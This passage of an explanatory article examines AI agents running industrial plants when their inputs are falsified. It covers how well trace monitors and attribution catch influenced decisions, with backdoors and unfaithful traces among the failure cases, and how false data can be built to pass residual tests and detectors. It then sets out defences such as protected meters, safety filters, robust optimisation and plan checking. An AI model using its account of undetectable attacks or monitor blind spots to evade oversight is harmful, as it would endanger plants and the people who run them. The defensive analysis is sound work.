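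It seems to have caught half, but about 20 of the 60 decisions could have happened anyway. If the note caused the other 40 and all 30 reports concern those, the monitor caught 75% of the decisions that mattered. If 20 of the reports concern decisions that would have happened anyway, it caught only 10 of the 40, or 25%. Fu and colleagues derive the general version. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the rates of the decision with and without the added information, let $s$ be the share that the monitor reports, and let $R=(p_1-p_0)/p_1$. The share $r$ of caused decisions that the monitor detects satisfies

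$$\max\left\{0,\frac{s+R-1}{R}\right\}\le r\le\min\left\{1,\frac{s}{R}\right\}.$$

The upper limit is the monitorability score that Guan and colleagues introduced in 2025, so a rise in that score alone doesn't prove that monitors have become better at catching the decisions that an input caused.

Fu and colleagues then tried to train models to write more useful traces. They built pairs of tasks in which one version contained something extra, such as a medical finding, a contract clause, a suggested answer or pressure to deceive. In one method, they privately told a copy of the model to describe the role of the extra material, and the model learned from that copy's responses. Another rewarded traces that a monitor judged informative. In a third, the model wrote its own responses and learned from a guided copy's feedback on them.

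On twelve tasks from a separate set of tests, all three methods generally raised both the upper and the lower score. In one exception, a small model's upper score rose by 12.45 points on logic problems with suggested answers while its lower score fell by 6.22, so it is unclear whether monitoring improved.

Training of this kind might lead the pump agent to mention the maintenance note. That would help, because an operator who reads about the note can check the sensor. The trace would then be faithful, but it would still be based on false data. For a false vibration reading of 2 mm/s, the training would probably change very little, since an agent has no reason to conceal a reading that looks healthy.

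The researchers in these experiments also knew which input they had inserted and could run the model again without it. A plant operator doesn't know which of hundreds of inputs is false, or whether any of them is.

### A trained policy with no trace

A trained policy outputs an action without explaining it. Engineers can explain the action afterwards with an *attribution method*, which gives each input a share of the responsibility for the decision, usually by comparing the inputs with a baseline such as an average day.

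Checking each input's share separately can miss an attack. The policy described earlier set a battery's charging rate by multiplying each of 31 inputs by 0.1, so an input's share is 0.1 times its difference from the baseline. If an attacker shifts every input by 0.05, each share changes by only 0.005. If ordinary weather and prices often move an input by 0.2, which changes its share by 0.02, none of the false changes would stand out, even though together they turn charging into discharging.

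Attribution does better when an attacker falsifies one reading by a large amount. It may correctly identify that reading as the main reason for the decision, so an investigator knows where to look. But it would identify the same reading if the value were true, because it explains how the policy responded to its inputs. Attribution is computed from those inputs and the policy's fixed parameters, so the data processing inequality applies to it as it does to a trace.

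Attribution could be more useful against poisoned training, because the fault is then in the policy itself. If a cooling policy had learned to reduce cooling as a hall got hotter, an engineer could recognise this as wrong without knowing whether any current reading was false. A backdoor would be harder to find this way, because the policy's actions and explanations look normal until the trigger appears.

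*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries, encourages owners to explore models and tools that make AI decisions easier to understand. It says that whether these techniques would be adequate for operational technology is an "open question". The guidance addresses auditing and safety in general. Falsified data pose a harder problem, because even a perfect explanation of a decision would leave the data unchecked.

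### What a trace can still show

Traces are still useful because they can show which reading a decision was based on, and therefore which instrument to check. There is a little direct evidence of this from industry. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, an agent on a production line justified one command by naming the sensor that had detected a workpiece. Human evaluators gave this reason five out of five for plausibility.

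The same evaluation shows why a plausible explanation is a poor test of whether a command is correct. When a conveyor failed to move, the agent should have alerted a supervisor. Instead, it ran the conveyor backwards, explaining that this might clear a jam. Evaluators knew the command was wrong but still rated the agent's reason three out of five. An operator who didn't know the right answer might have found it more convincing.

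An agent can also note in its trace that a value looks implausible. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) describes an agent designed to do this for machines that process long sheets of material. The agent compares performance with a baseline and starts a diagnosis when the difference exceeds twice the normal variation. Its possible explanations include worn bearings, changes in the material, and drifting or noisy sensors. The paper does not test this design against tampering.

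A similar agent might have noticed the sudden fall in the machine hall's power use if power was one of its performance measures. It could then have listed a faulty thermometer as a possible cause, though its readings could not have confirmed this. But in the earlier experiments with unreliable tools, agents sometimes questioned a false result and then used it anyway, so a monitor should treat such a remark as a reason to stop and check.

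Language models do better when the system gives them something to compare with the readings. In *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (2026), a simulation running alongside the plant helped decide when a language model should write a threat report. In a 1,400-step run with four attacks, neither of the two models tested raised a false alarm outside the attacks, while a comparison detector flagged 273 normal windows. The paper credits this to strict rules about when to call the model, a fixed report format and a filter that removed physically inconsistent reports. The language model mainly described mismatches that the simulation had exposed.

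Traces may be most valuable after the damage is done. Once a second thermometer showed that the hall was at 30 °C, the trace could show when the agent reduced its estimate of the heat load, and that it did so because of one thermometer. An investigator could then find every later decision that depended on that thermometer. CISA recommends logging the AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines, so that investigators can trace its decisions. The advice is sensible, but the guidance includes no test of how much such logs help. Keeping the inputs as well as the trace is important because an unfaithful trace might omit the note that misled the agent.

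### Why operators may believe the agent's account

An operator who reviews the agent's reasoning could in principle notice what the agent missed, because people know things that are not in the data, such as that the hall felt warm that morning. But an operator in a control room often has only the same readings as the agent, and then the limit on a monitor applies to the operator too. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) reports a small study, with ten participants and simple simulations, in which people could not reliably distinguish normal observations from false ones that were statistically consistent with them.

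A clear trace should barely reassure such an operator. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 1% chance that the readings are false, and a monitor with the 11% catch rate and 1% false-alarm rate finds nothing wrong with the trace. The chance should fall to

$$\frac{0.01\times 0.89}{0.01\times 0.89+0.99\times 0.99}\approx 0.9\%.$$

In practice, a fluent and correct explanation is likely to reassure people much more than that. The operator can follow and agree with each step, which feels like checking the decision. At Texas City, a false level reading convinced the control room operator without any written explanation.

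The agent's record adds to this confidence, because owners judge an optimiser by results such as energy saved, limits respected and stoppages avoided. In the hall, the log would show success on both energy and temperature. CISA advises owners to set performance indicators for their AI systems and track them over time. This would catch an agent whose performance was declining, but indicators calculated from falsified readings could make the attack look like an improvement. An operator who wanted to override the agent would have to argue against a good record without any contrary reading as evidence.

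Long reliance on an agent may also leave operators less able to notice problems themselves. CISA warns that people who depend too heavily on AI can miss critical safety information if the AI misses it, and can lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand. It recommends asking for clear documentation of how the AI reaches its decisions, so that people can validate its outputs. If an agent has been deceived, this documentation would let people check its reasoning but would not expose the false premise behind it.

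CISA also addresses the premise directly by suggesting that staff be trained to check the AI's output against other sources, including separate temperature or vibration sensors and their own senses. In the machine hall, an operator who walked in and noticed the heat would have had evidence that the agent's trace could not provide.

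## What can detect the false input from outside the agent?

An agent's reasoning can look the same whether its readings are true or false, so catching a false reading means comparing it with something else, usually starting with the plant's other readings. Meters measure connected quantities. For example, the power flowing into a junction has to equal the power flowing out. If someone changes only one reading, it may no longer be consistent with the others.

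### The residual test

State estimation software in a grid control room checks this fit every time it runs. In the simplest version, the readings depend on the grid's condition through

$$z = Hx + e,$$

where $z$ is the list of $m$ readings, $x$ holds the $n$ unknown quantities that describe the grid, and $e$ is the meters' error. $H$ is a table of fixed numbers that depends on how the grid is wired. The software finds the values of $x$ that fit the readings best,

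$$\hat{x} = (H^TWH)^{-1}H^TWz,$$

where $W$ gives more weight to the more accurate meters. The *residual* is the part of the readings that this estimate fails to explain, $r = z - H\hat{x}$. The software raises an alarm if the length of the residual, $\lVert r\rVert$, exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Engineers know how large the residual should be from ordinary meter error, so they can set $\tau$ to produce whatever false-alarm rate they will accept.

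The test needs more readings than unknowns. If the numbers are equal, some value of $x$ normally fits the readings perfectly, so the residual is zero. The overheated machine hall had this problem. The agent had one thermometer and one adjustable heat term, so it could explain any temperature by changing that term.

Extra readings are not enough either, as Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) proved in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*. Suppose the attacker picks any list of errors $c$ and adds $Hc$ to the readings. The new estimate is

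$$\hat{x}_a = (H^TWH)^{-1}H^TW(z+Hc) = \hat{x} + (H^TWH)^{-1}(H^TWH)c = \hat{x}+c,$$

and the new residual is

$$(z+Hc) - H(\hat{x}+c) = z - H\hat{x}.$$

The estimate has moved by exactly $c$, but the residual has not changed, so the false readings pass the test whenever the true ones would have. Researchers call this an *unobservable attack*.

Two meters are enough to show it. Suppose two equally accurate meters measure the same quantity $x$, whose true value is 10, but one reads $x$ and the other reads $2x$.

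| Readings | Estimate of $x$ | Unexplained part of each reading | Length of the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 (true) | 10 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 13 and 20 | 10.6 | 2.4 and −1.2 | 2.7 |
| 13 and 26 | 13 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

Changing one meter's reading leaves a residual of about 2.7, but changing both in the right proportion leaves none. Even when only one is changed (the middle row), the operator learns only that the meters disagree. The true value might be 10 with the first meter reading high, or 13 with the second reading low.

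Liu and colleagues found that altering ten meters on a simulated grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters was usually enough to put a chosen error into one of the unknowns. Their attacker has to know $H$, which they say is generally hard to obtain. Their proof covers a linear approximation of a grid.

To detect the attack, the defender has to add information beyond the existing readings. A grid whose true condition was $x+c$ would produce the same readings as the attack, so *any* method that uses only this model should fail, as *Structural-constrained Methods for the Identification of Unobservable False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) points out.

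### Protecting the right meters

One way to add information is to make some readings impossible to falsify, for instance with guards, cameras or tamper-proof communication. Suppose nobody can alter the second of the two meters. A hidden attack has to change the readings by $c$ and $2c$, but the second change must be zero, so $c$ is zero and no hidden attack is possible.

The attacker can still make a change small enough to pass as meter error. If the alarm sounds when the residual's length exceeds 1, the attacker can raise the first reading by up to about 1.1 undetected, which moves the estimate by 0.22. If the operator had protected the first meter instead, the attacker could have raised the second reading by up to about 2.2 and moved the estimate by 0.89. Protecting the second meter, which is more sensitive, therefore limits the undetected shift in the estimate to about a quarter of what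 it would be if the first were protected.

The choice of which meters to protect matters even more when there are more unknowns. Suppose two pipes carry flows $x$ and $y$, and three meters read $x$, $y$ and $x+y$. If the operator protects only the meter for the total, an attacker can add 3 to the reading for $x$ and subtract 3 from the reading for $y$, and all three readings still agree. Protecting any two of the three meters prevents this. A load redistribution attack changes the demand readings on a power grid in the same way.

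*Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (Bi and Zhang, 2013) proves that protecting a set of meters rules out hidden attacks on certain quantities if and only if the operator could work out those quantities from the protected meters alone. Protecting every quantity therefore takes at least as many meters as there are unknowns, which could be several hundred on a large grid. An operator who can't afford that might start with the substations that matter most. Finding the cheapest set of meters to protect them is computationally hard, but the paper gives an approximate method that takes seconds on a 300-bus grid, where an exact method may take days.

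The guarantee assumes that the protected readings arrive. *A Detection Mechanism against Load-Redistribution Attacks in Smart Grids* (Kaviani and Hedman, 2019) cites work which found that, if attackers also jam readings, an attack could still be possible with all but one of the meters protected.

### Sensors that measure something different

A second thermometer in the machine hall would have exposed the attack, unless the attacker had altered both. Altering both may take little extra work if they share a cable, a supplier and software.

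A different kind of measurement is harder to make consistent with the false input. The agent cut the cooling because it concluded that the machines were producing less heat. Most machines turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a meter on their power supply would have shown no matching fall in power use. To stay hidden, the attacker would have had to falsify the meter's readings too, by the right amount and at the right time.

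Someone has to choose the pairs of measurements for these comparisons in advance and decide how closely they should agree. The comparisons also trigger alarms when an instrument fails without any tampering, although most owners would want to know about that anyway.

### Predictions from past behaviour

A plant's recent past also limits what its next reading can be. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2021) used this in *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* to protect a trained policy that cools a building. One neural network predicts the current temperature from the last 20 readings and control actions. A second compares the prediction with the sensor's reading and selects the more believable value for the policy to act on.

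The system was tested on simulated buildings in a Californian August, with a comfort range of 19 to 24 °C. In one kind of fault, each reading had a fixed chance of being replaced by a random number between 10 and 40 °C. The other kind had a 10% chance of starting at each step and lasted up to five steps. The table shows how often the temperature left the comfort range.

| Building and fault | Ordinary policy | With prediction and selection |
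|---|---|---|
| One zone, 10% of readings random | 1.18% | 0.16% |
| One zone, 80% of readings random | 11.19% | 0.20% |
| One zone, faults lasting five steps | 4.17% | 1.87% |
| Four zones, 80% of readings random (worst zone) | 59.56% | 4.06% |
| Four zones, faults lasting five steps (worst zone) | 43.19% | 18.09% |

The building stayed comfortable even when four in five readings were false, although the energy cost in the four-zone building was 24% higher than in fault-free operation. Xu and colleagues report the effect on temperature, but not how often the second network correctly rejected false readings or wrongly rejected true ones.

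Lasting faults did much more damage, which is a bad sign for protection against attacks. A random number between 10 and 40 °C is usually far from the truth, and the next reading may well be correct. An attacker would more likely choose a small, steady error like the one in the machine hall. After 20 false readings, the predictor's whole history would be false, and it might predict the next false value, though the study did not test this. The predictor also has to learn from clean data, which Xu and colleagues assume an owner can collect in a new building's first few days.

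### Readings that change too fast

Broda-Milian and colleagues tried to detect their quieter attack on the building battery, which changed most inputs by up to 3% of their range. They first compared the overall distribution of the altered readings over a simulated year with that of the true ones. To measure normal variation, they repeatedly split each day's true readings at random into two halves and compared the halves. The altered readings differed from the true ones by less than any of these pairs of halves differed from each other, so this test did not detect the attack.

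They then compared the two sets of hour-to-hour changes, and the test gave a 0% probability that both came from the same distribution.

The attacker calculates each hour's false values separately, so each reading can be plausible even when the change between readings is wrong. Suppose the outdoor temperature rises from 20 to 20.5 °C in an hour. The attacker adds 1.2 °C to the first reading and subtracts 1.2 °C from the second, because those changes do the most harm at each moment. The agent receives 21.2 and then 19.3 °C. Both are ordinary temperatures, but together they show the air cooling by 1.9 °C when it actually warmed by 0.5 °C.

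A limit on how much readings can change each hour would still have missed most of the false input, because 97.6% of the false hourly changes were within the normal range. The false readings stood out only because large changes were too common. The researchers also had the true readings for comparison, but an operator has only past data, and new electric cars or shifting weather can change the usual patterns without an attack. The test used a year of readings, so it does not show whether anyone could spot a few altered hours, which might be enough to cause a damaging peak in demand.

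The first test was still useful against less capable attackers because it could detect attacks that changed inputs by more than 3%. The attacker who worked only from records needed changes about four times that size to cancel the savings of the agent with fixed charging levels.

### Small test signals

A plant can also check its sensors by *physical watermarking*, which means making small, random changes and looking for their effect in the readings. In the machine hall, the controller could add or subtract 5 kW of cooling at random at each step. If the hall settles between steps, the temperature should fall or rise by 0.5 °C.

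Suppose the thermometer's own random error is typically 0.5 °C, so a single response is hard to see. Averaging over 16 steps reduces the error to $0.5/\sqrt{16}=0.125$ °C, which makes a missing response fairly clear. At one step every five minutes, that takes 80 minutes. A gentler test of 1 kW changes the temperature by only 0.1 °C and needs 400 steps, or about 33 hours, for an equally clear result.

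The stronger test requires more cooling. To keep the hall at or below 27 °C, the controller has to average 85 kW instead of 80 kW when the test subtracts 5 kW, and 81 kW when it subtracts 1 kW.

Test signals work well against a replayed recording like the one in Stuxnet, because an old recording can't contain a response to a random change made today. They would have failed against the attack on the machine hall, since a thermometer that reads 3 °C low still rises and falls by the right amount. An attacker who can read the controller's commands might also work out the expected response and add it to a recording.

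### Detectors for load redistribution

Some of the best-developed detectors look for load redistribution attacks on power grids. They examine the pattern of demand that state estimation produces, because the residual test can miss the false readings that distort it.

*Detection and Localization of Load Redistribution Attacks on Large Scale Systems* (Pinceti, Sankar and Kosut, 2019) describes a detector that compares the current demand at every point on the grid with every hour on record. It raises an alarm if even the closest past hour is too different. The detector worked on a 30-bus grid but failed on the artificial Texas grid, which has 1,125 separate demands. An attack there changes only 100 to 200 of them, and ordinary variation in the rest hid those changes.

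Pinceti and colleagues solved this by dividing the grid into 35 neighbourhoods around its largest demands and checking each one separately. They tested 8,861 attacks that would have overloaded a line, using demand data for every hour of 2016. When the attacker could change each demand by 10% to 15%, the detector caught 80% to 100% of attacks, with false alarms in 0% to 3% of normal hours. It did poorly when the changes were very small, but it caught nearly all the attacks that would have caused a serious overload. They consider an overload of 2% or 3% unlikely to disrupt a grid.

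The false-alarm rate may be higher in real use. The researchers assigned hours to the test set at random, so when the detector checked 3 p.m. on a given day, its comparison data often included 2 p.m. and 4 p.m. from the same day. In a real control room, the detector would have only past data for comparison, and new patterns of demand would differ more from that data.

Kaviani and Hedman base their detector on physics instead of records. For each important line, they calculate how strongly demand at each bus affects the flow. The detector counts the buses where demand differs from the forecast by enough to matter and in the direction that would help overload the line. It raises an alarm if the count exceeds half of the buses that affect the line.

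On a modified version of the Polish grid model, this method flagged all 4,000 simulated attacks on two lines and none of 4,000 sets of random errors. For one of the lines, 1,168 buses counted as sensitive. Two typical attacks produced harmful differences at about 65% of them, compared with about 2% for random errors.

The design of the test probably explains part of this clean separation. The errors at different buses were random, so they seldom followed a common pattern. Real forecast errors often do, for example when a storm cools one region while another stays hot. The simulated attacks were also variations on a single optimal attack, with the changes removed at 150 of the 1,168 buses, so most of the pattern remained. A cleverer attacker might concentrate the changes at fewer than half of the sensitive buses. Kaviani and Hedman predict that this would greatly reduce the damage, but they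 did not test it.

### What still gets through

Any detector that compares a reading with recent ones has trouble catching slow changes. Suppose the machine hall's alarm sounds when the temperature reading jumps by more than 1 °C. An attacker who lowers the reading by 0.1 °C every five minutes reaches the full 3 °C error in two and a half hours without setting off the alarm. Pinceti and colleagues expect such slow attacks to evade grid detectors that rely on earlier samples. Comparing readings with a long record helps because it can reveal the total error, but only if the false readings are kept out of that record.

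Real sensors drift as well. Xu and colleagues cite a finding that sensor bias and drift account for more than a quarter of faults in one common type of ventilation unit. A technician with a calibrated thermometer can find the error whatever its cause, but only if the checks are frequent enough. An error that grows by 0.1 °C a day reaches 3 °C in a month, so yearly checks would be far too infrequent.

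A detector that compares the present with the past may also mistake rare but genuine conditions for an attack. A heatwave, a holiday or a large sporting event can produce demand unlike anything on record. Pinceti and colleagues leave such events to future work. An operator who responded to the false alarm by replacing the readings with a forecast would discard accurate data just when the forecast was least reliable.

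Operators may also start to ignore a detector that often raises false alarms, as Broda-Milian and colleagues warn. A detector that runs every hour with a 3% false alarm rate would raise about 263 false alarms a year, or five a week, on a grid that may never be attacked. If two detectors made independent errors, requiring both to agree would cut this to about eight a year, but if each caught 80% of attacks, the pair would catch only 64%. An unusual day would probably trigger both, so false alarms would actually fall by less.

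An attacker who knows the detector can design the false data to pass it. *Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks shaped to resemble normal operation could evade learned detectors on an industrial test rig. Most of the detection rates above come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector being tested, so they are likely to be too high for an attacker who knows the detector.

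A detector limits what an attacker can do even if the attacker avoids setting it off. Suppose the machine hall has a second thermometer that nobody can tamper with, and an alarm sounds if the two differ by more than 0.5 °C. An attacker who knows this can make the first thermometer read 0.5 °C low indefinitely. The agent then lets the hall settle at 27.5 °C instead of 30 °C.

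## Which safeguards limit the harm when detection fails?

Some false readings will get past any detector. Other safeguards can limit the damage, but only if they still work when the agent's inputs are false.

### Limits on actions and limits on readings

A limit on an action restricts the command itself. Suppose the local controller in the machine hall never sets the cooling power below 70 kW. Because the thermometer reads 3 °C low, the agent requests only 50 kW, but the hall still gets 70 kW and settles at 28 °C instead of 30 °C. The controller compares the request with a fixed number, so the false reading does not affect the limit.

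A limit on a reading, such as keeping the hall at or below 27 °C, depends on a measurement and usually on a prediction too. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) draws the same distinction between limits on actions and limits on readings for trained agents on power grids. Restricting the agent's actions is straightforward, but keeping the resulting voltages and power flows safe requires an accurate model of the grid. Some training methods only encourage the agent to respect such limits. Others guarantee in theory that it will, but the guarantee may not hold on a real grid that differs from the simulation.

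Fixed action limits can waste energy. If the machines really did produce less heat and 50 kW were enough, the 70 kW minimum would waste 20 kW. The minimum also protects the hall only for the heat loads that the engineers planned for. If new machines raised the uncooled temperature from 35 to 38 °C, 70 kW would let the hall reach 31 °C. Keeping it at 27 °C would then require a minimum of 110 kW, which would leave the agent almost nothing to optimise.

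Real action limits can be wide. At one of the two sites where Google's agent ran, Luo and colleagues allowed chiller setpoints from 40 to 52 °F. If the water had to stay below 45 °F, a false reading could lead the agent to make it about seven degrees too warm without exceeding the allowed range. Limits also tend to loosen. Several times, the engineers relaxed the agent's limits after finding that they ruled out actions the rule-based controller had taken. One of the temperature limits was calculated partly from measurements, so a false measurement could have moved it.

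A *rate limit* restricts how fast a command can change. If the agent can cut cooling by only 5 kW an hour, going from 80 to 50 kW takes six hours. The hall would still reach 30 °C if nobody intervened, but a technician who checks it with a handheld thermometer every two hours would catch the problem by the time the hall reached 28 °C. The limit should apply only to cuts, because the hall may need extra cooling quickly.

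Neither kind of limit would have saved the pump with the false maintenance note, because the agent could damage it just by leaving it running. A fixed rule could stop the pump if nobody inspected it within an hour of a vibration alarm, provided the agent could not cancel the rule.

### Safety filters and independent protection

A *safety filter* sits between the agent and the equipment and changes unsafe commands as little as possible. A common design defines a margin $h(x)$ that is positive when the plant is safe. In the hall, this could be 27 °C minus the temperature. If the agent asks for $u_{\text{agent}}$, the filter chooses the command $u$ that solves

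$$\min_u\ (u-u_{\text{agent}})^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x_{t+1})\ge(1-\gamma)\,h(x_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.5$, the margin can shrink by at most half in one step.

A filter that shares the agent's sensors fails along with the agent when those sensors are wrong. Suppose the hall's limit is 27 °C and the hall is at 26 °C, but the thermometer reads 23 °C. The filter calculates a margin of 4 °C and lets that margin fall to 2 °C, so the hall can warm by two degrees to 28 °C. With a correct reading, the filter would have allowed a rise of only half a degree.

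*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for drones that does not rely on any particular sensor. It requires only that no more than a stated number of sensors give false readings. For each set of sensors that could be the accurate ones, the filter calculates what state of the drone would fit their recent readings. It then allows only commands that are safe in every state it finds.

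The table applies this idea to the hall. The true temperature is 27 °C, and at most one thermometer is false.

| Thermometers | Readings | Possible temperatures | What the filter can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 24 °C | Any | Nothing reliable |
| Two | 24 and 27 °C | 24 or 27 °C | Plan for 27 °C |
| Three | 24, 27 and 27 °C | 27 °C | Plan for 27 °C |

With two thermometers the hall stays safe, but it wastes power whenever the higher reading is the false one.

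*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) provides the theory behind the filter. If up to $s$ sensors are false, the controller can be certain of the plant's condition only if the remaining sensors would still be enough to determine it after the loss of any $2s$. If they would be enough only after the loss of any $s$, the controller gets a finite list of possible conditions, as with the two thermometers. That can still be enough for safety, particularly if the possibilities differ only in ways that do not affect the safety limit. These results hold even if the attacker knows the whole system and the defence, but they cover only linear systems and a fixed set of false sensors.

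In simulations and on a real drone, the filter kept the drone safe under sensor attacks. The controller had two copies of every position and velocity measurement. When no command is safe in every possible condition, the drone receives an order to stop moving. A refinery has no equally simple way to stop, and restarting it can be dangerous, as the Texas City explosion showed. The filter's assumption about how many sensors are false may also be hard to justify in a plant where many sensors share a network.

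A safety instrumented system avoids the problem by using its own sensors. Suppose it shuts down the machines when a separate thermometer reaches 29 °C. The agent's false reading does not affect this shutdown, so the hall never reaches 30 °C, but the attacker has still caused a stoppage. An attacker who preferred gradual wear could choose a smaller false reading and hold the hall at 28.5 °C to avoid a shutdown.

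Repeated attacks can also cause this protection to fail sooner, because the plant needs it more often. Suppose the system fails to act once in every 100 times the plant needs it. If accidents create that need once every ten years, the plant can expect one failure in 1,000 years, but if false readings create it every month, the plant can expect one in about eight years. Owners should therefore investigate unexplained shutdowns, even harmless ones. They also have to test the equipment, because it can jam without anyone noticing, as the independent high-level alarm did at Texas City.

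### Planning for the worst reading

*Robust optimisation* assumes that the readings may be wrong by up to a stated amount and chooses the cheapest action that would be safe anyway. If the error is at most $\varepsilon$, the agent solves

$$\min_a\ J(a,\hat{x})\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(a,x)\le 0\ \text{ for every }x\text{ with }|x-\hat{x}|\le\varepsilon.$$

The agent in the machine hall has to aim for a reading of 24 °C to tolerate a thermometer that reads 3 °C low. When the thermometer is accurate, this takes 110 kW instead of 80 kW, which is 37.5% more power. When someone makes it read 3 °C low, the agent uses 80 kW and the hall settles at exactly 27 °C. The table shows the effect of tolerating smaller errors.

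| Error the agent tolerates | Power with an accurate thermometer | Extra power | True temperature when the thermometer reads 3 °C low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 80 kW | 0% | 30 °C |
| 0.5 °C | 85 kW | 6.25% | 29.5 °C |
| 1 °C | 90 kW | 12.5% | 29 °C |
| 3 °C | 110 kW | 37.5% | 27 °C |

A good detector reduces the extra power this protection needs. If an alarm would expose any error above 0.5 °C, the agent only has to tolerate errors up to 0.5 °C, which takes an extra 5 kW.

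Whether the full margin is worth its cost depends on how likely an attack is. Drawing an extra 30 kW all year uses about 263,000 kWh, which costs roughly $26,000 at 10 cents per kWh. The owner must pay this every year but can only guess how often attacks will happen. For an owner who expects one such attack in 100 years, the margin pays for itself only if the attack would do more than about $2.6 million of damage.

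Other safeguards also reduce efficiency to make a system more tolerant of errors. Power grids keep contingency margins to withstand equipment failures, and adversarial training gives a trained policy some tolerance of false inputs, though without a guarantee.

### A building that follows the grid's orders

In *Sensor Attacks and Resilient Defense on HVAC Systems*, Tian, Sun and Qiao (2023) applied robust optimisation to a simulated building that adjusts its power use to help the electricity grid. The grid operator sends a new power target every five minutes. A model predictive controller changes the airflow every 30 seconds to meet the target while keeping the rooms comfortable. The controller relies on temperature readings from the rooms and from the cooled air entering them. An attacker could falsify these readings without hacking, for instance by covering the sensors with insulation.

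The attacker in the simulation chose false temperatures that would push the building's power use as far as possible from the target. The building's standard fault-detection rules allow some tolerance for ordinary errors, and the false readings stayed within it, so none of the relevant rules triggered an alarm.

Tian and colleagues' resilient controller works without identifying the false readings. It assumes that their average error and their spread stay within stated bounds, then chooses the airflow that gives the smallest expected error under the worst pattern of readings those bounds allow. Guarding against the worst individual readings would have been too cautious to be practical. The calculation took about six seconds on average, well within the 30 seconds available.

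| Controller | Readings | Typical gap between actual and target power |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | True | 0.92 kW |
| Ordinary | False | 9.76 kW |
| Resilient | False | 2.64 kW |

A more detailed simulation of the same building gave similar results. The typical gap under attack fell 70.5%, from 9.18 kW to 2.71 kW, and the room stayed near its target of 24 °C.

This is a large improvement, but the error is still almost three times the ordinary controller's error with true readings. Tian and colleagues give no figure for the resilient controller when nobody is attacking, so the protection's effect on normal performance is unknown. The test covered one simulated day in one building, and the false readings followed the same kind of pattern the controller was designed to withstand. An attacker who exceeded the assumed bounds might do more damage. The benefit was also commercial, since a building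 that misses its power targets could lose its place in the energy market but endangers nobody.

### Checking a language model's plan

A language-model agent can propose almost anything, so developers often have other software check its plans before they reach the equipment. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system for handling plant faults. Monitoring software detects and identifies the fault. A language model then selects a recovery path from a database of the plant's equipment and rules, and a second call to the model turns the path into commands or new setpoints. A simulator runs the commands, and ordinary software checks the simulated result against interlocks, operating limits and the time allowed for recovery. If the plan fails, the model gets an explanation and tries again. If no plan passes in time, a fallback takes over.

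The researchers tested two small models on two simulated processes. One was a batch process that fills and empties four tanks. The other was a chemical reactor with a faulty pump, a stuck cooling valve or a gradual loss of cooling.

| Process | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 60 of 60 runs | 51 of 60 runs |
| Reactor | 28 of 30 runs | 23 of 30 runs |

A reactor run counted as a success only if a plan from the model passed the checks. With the stuck cooling valve, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four of ten runs, and most of the failed runs ended when it used up its five retries. The checks still worked in those runs, because they stopped inadequate plans from reaching the reactor.

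Most of the checks assume that the readings are true, however.

| Check | Does it depend on true readings? |
|---|---|
| Commands stay within the equipment's fixed ranges | No |
| The simulated plant stays within its interlocks and limits | Yes, because the simulation starts from the readings |
| The simulated plant recovers quickly and smoothly | Yes, for the same reason |
| The plan suits the fault | Yes, because the monitoring software identifies the fault from the readings |
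| The fallback takes over if no plan passes in time | No, although the fallback may itself use false readings |

Suppose this system controlled the machine hall and the agent proposed cutting the cooling from 80 to 50 kW. The simulator would start from the false reading of 24 °C and predict a final temperature of 27 °C, which is at the limit, so the plan would pass. The limit and the simulator's physics would both be correct.

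Vyas, Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator can test a plan only against faults that engineers have modelled in advance. They add that a real plant with noisy sensors would need checks that allow for uncertainty, for example by using a range of values. In the hall, the system could run the simulation twice, once from 24 °C and once from 27 °C. The second run would end at 30 °C and the plan would fail. This amounts to robust optimisation and has the same drawback, because the system would also reject the plan on days when the heat load really had fallen.

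The database that stores the operating limits also needs protection. If someone changed a limit, the model and the software that checks its plans could both use the false value.

### What a human approver can add

A person who approves the agent's actions from a screen usually sees the same false readings as the agent, so approval protects the machine hall only if someone checks the temperature there with a handheld thermometer.

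Checking every action this way is impractical, and approvers who had to do it would soon go back to reading the screen. If each check took 15 minutes, an agent's 288 decisions a day would require 72 hours of work, or three people working around the clock.

The hall's owner could instead require approval only for cooling below 70 kW. The agent could still increase cooling without approval. If the heat load had really fallen and the agent had to wait 20 minutes for approval to use 50 kW, the delay would waste about 7 kWh.

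This arrangement works because the hall is safe while the agent waits, but waiting is dangerous with the failing pump. Stopping the pump while a technician brings a portable vibration meter would mean an hour of downtime, but leaving it running in the meantime risks a 40-hour failure. The plant should therefore default to the safer option until someone has checked. In a fast process, there may be no time for a person to check. Even the automated system for handling faults averaged 33 to 52 seconds per run, and its designers rule it out for processes that need a response within milliseconds.

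### Falling back to conventional control

Switching off the agent does not correct a false reading. A thermostat that takes over from the agent but uses the same thermometer helps only if its setpoint leaves a margin, like the 24 °C in the earlier comparison. A fallback that ran the cooling at a fixed 80 kW would also bring the hall to 27 °C, as long as the heat load was normal.

Something also has to trigger the switch. The automatic triggers for Google's agent would not respond to a false reading that made the plant look normal. An outside trigger, such as a shutdown by the safety instrumented system or a technician's measurement, would be more reliable. Switching could also be scheduled. In the hall, alternating daily, as in Google's tests, would return control to a cautious thermostat every other day.

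### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and their partners recommend several of these safeguards in voluntary guidance published in December 2025.

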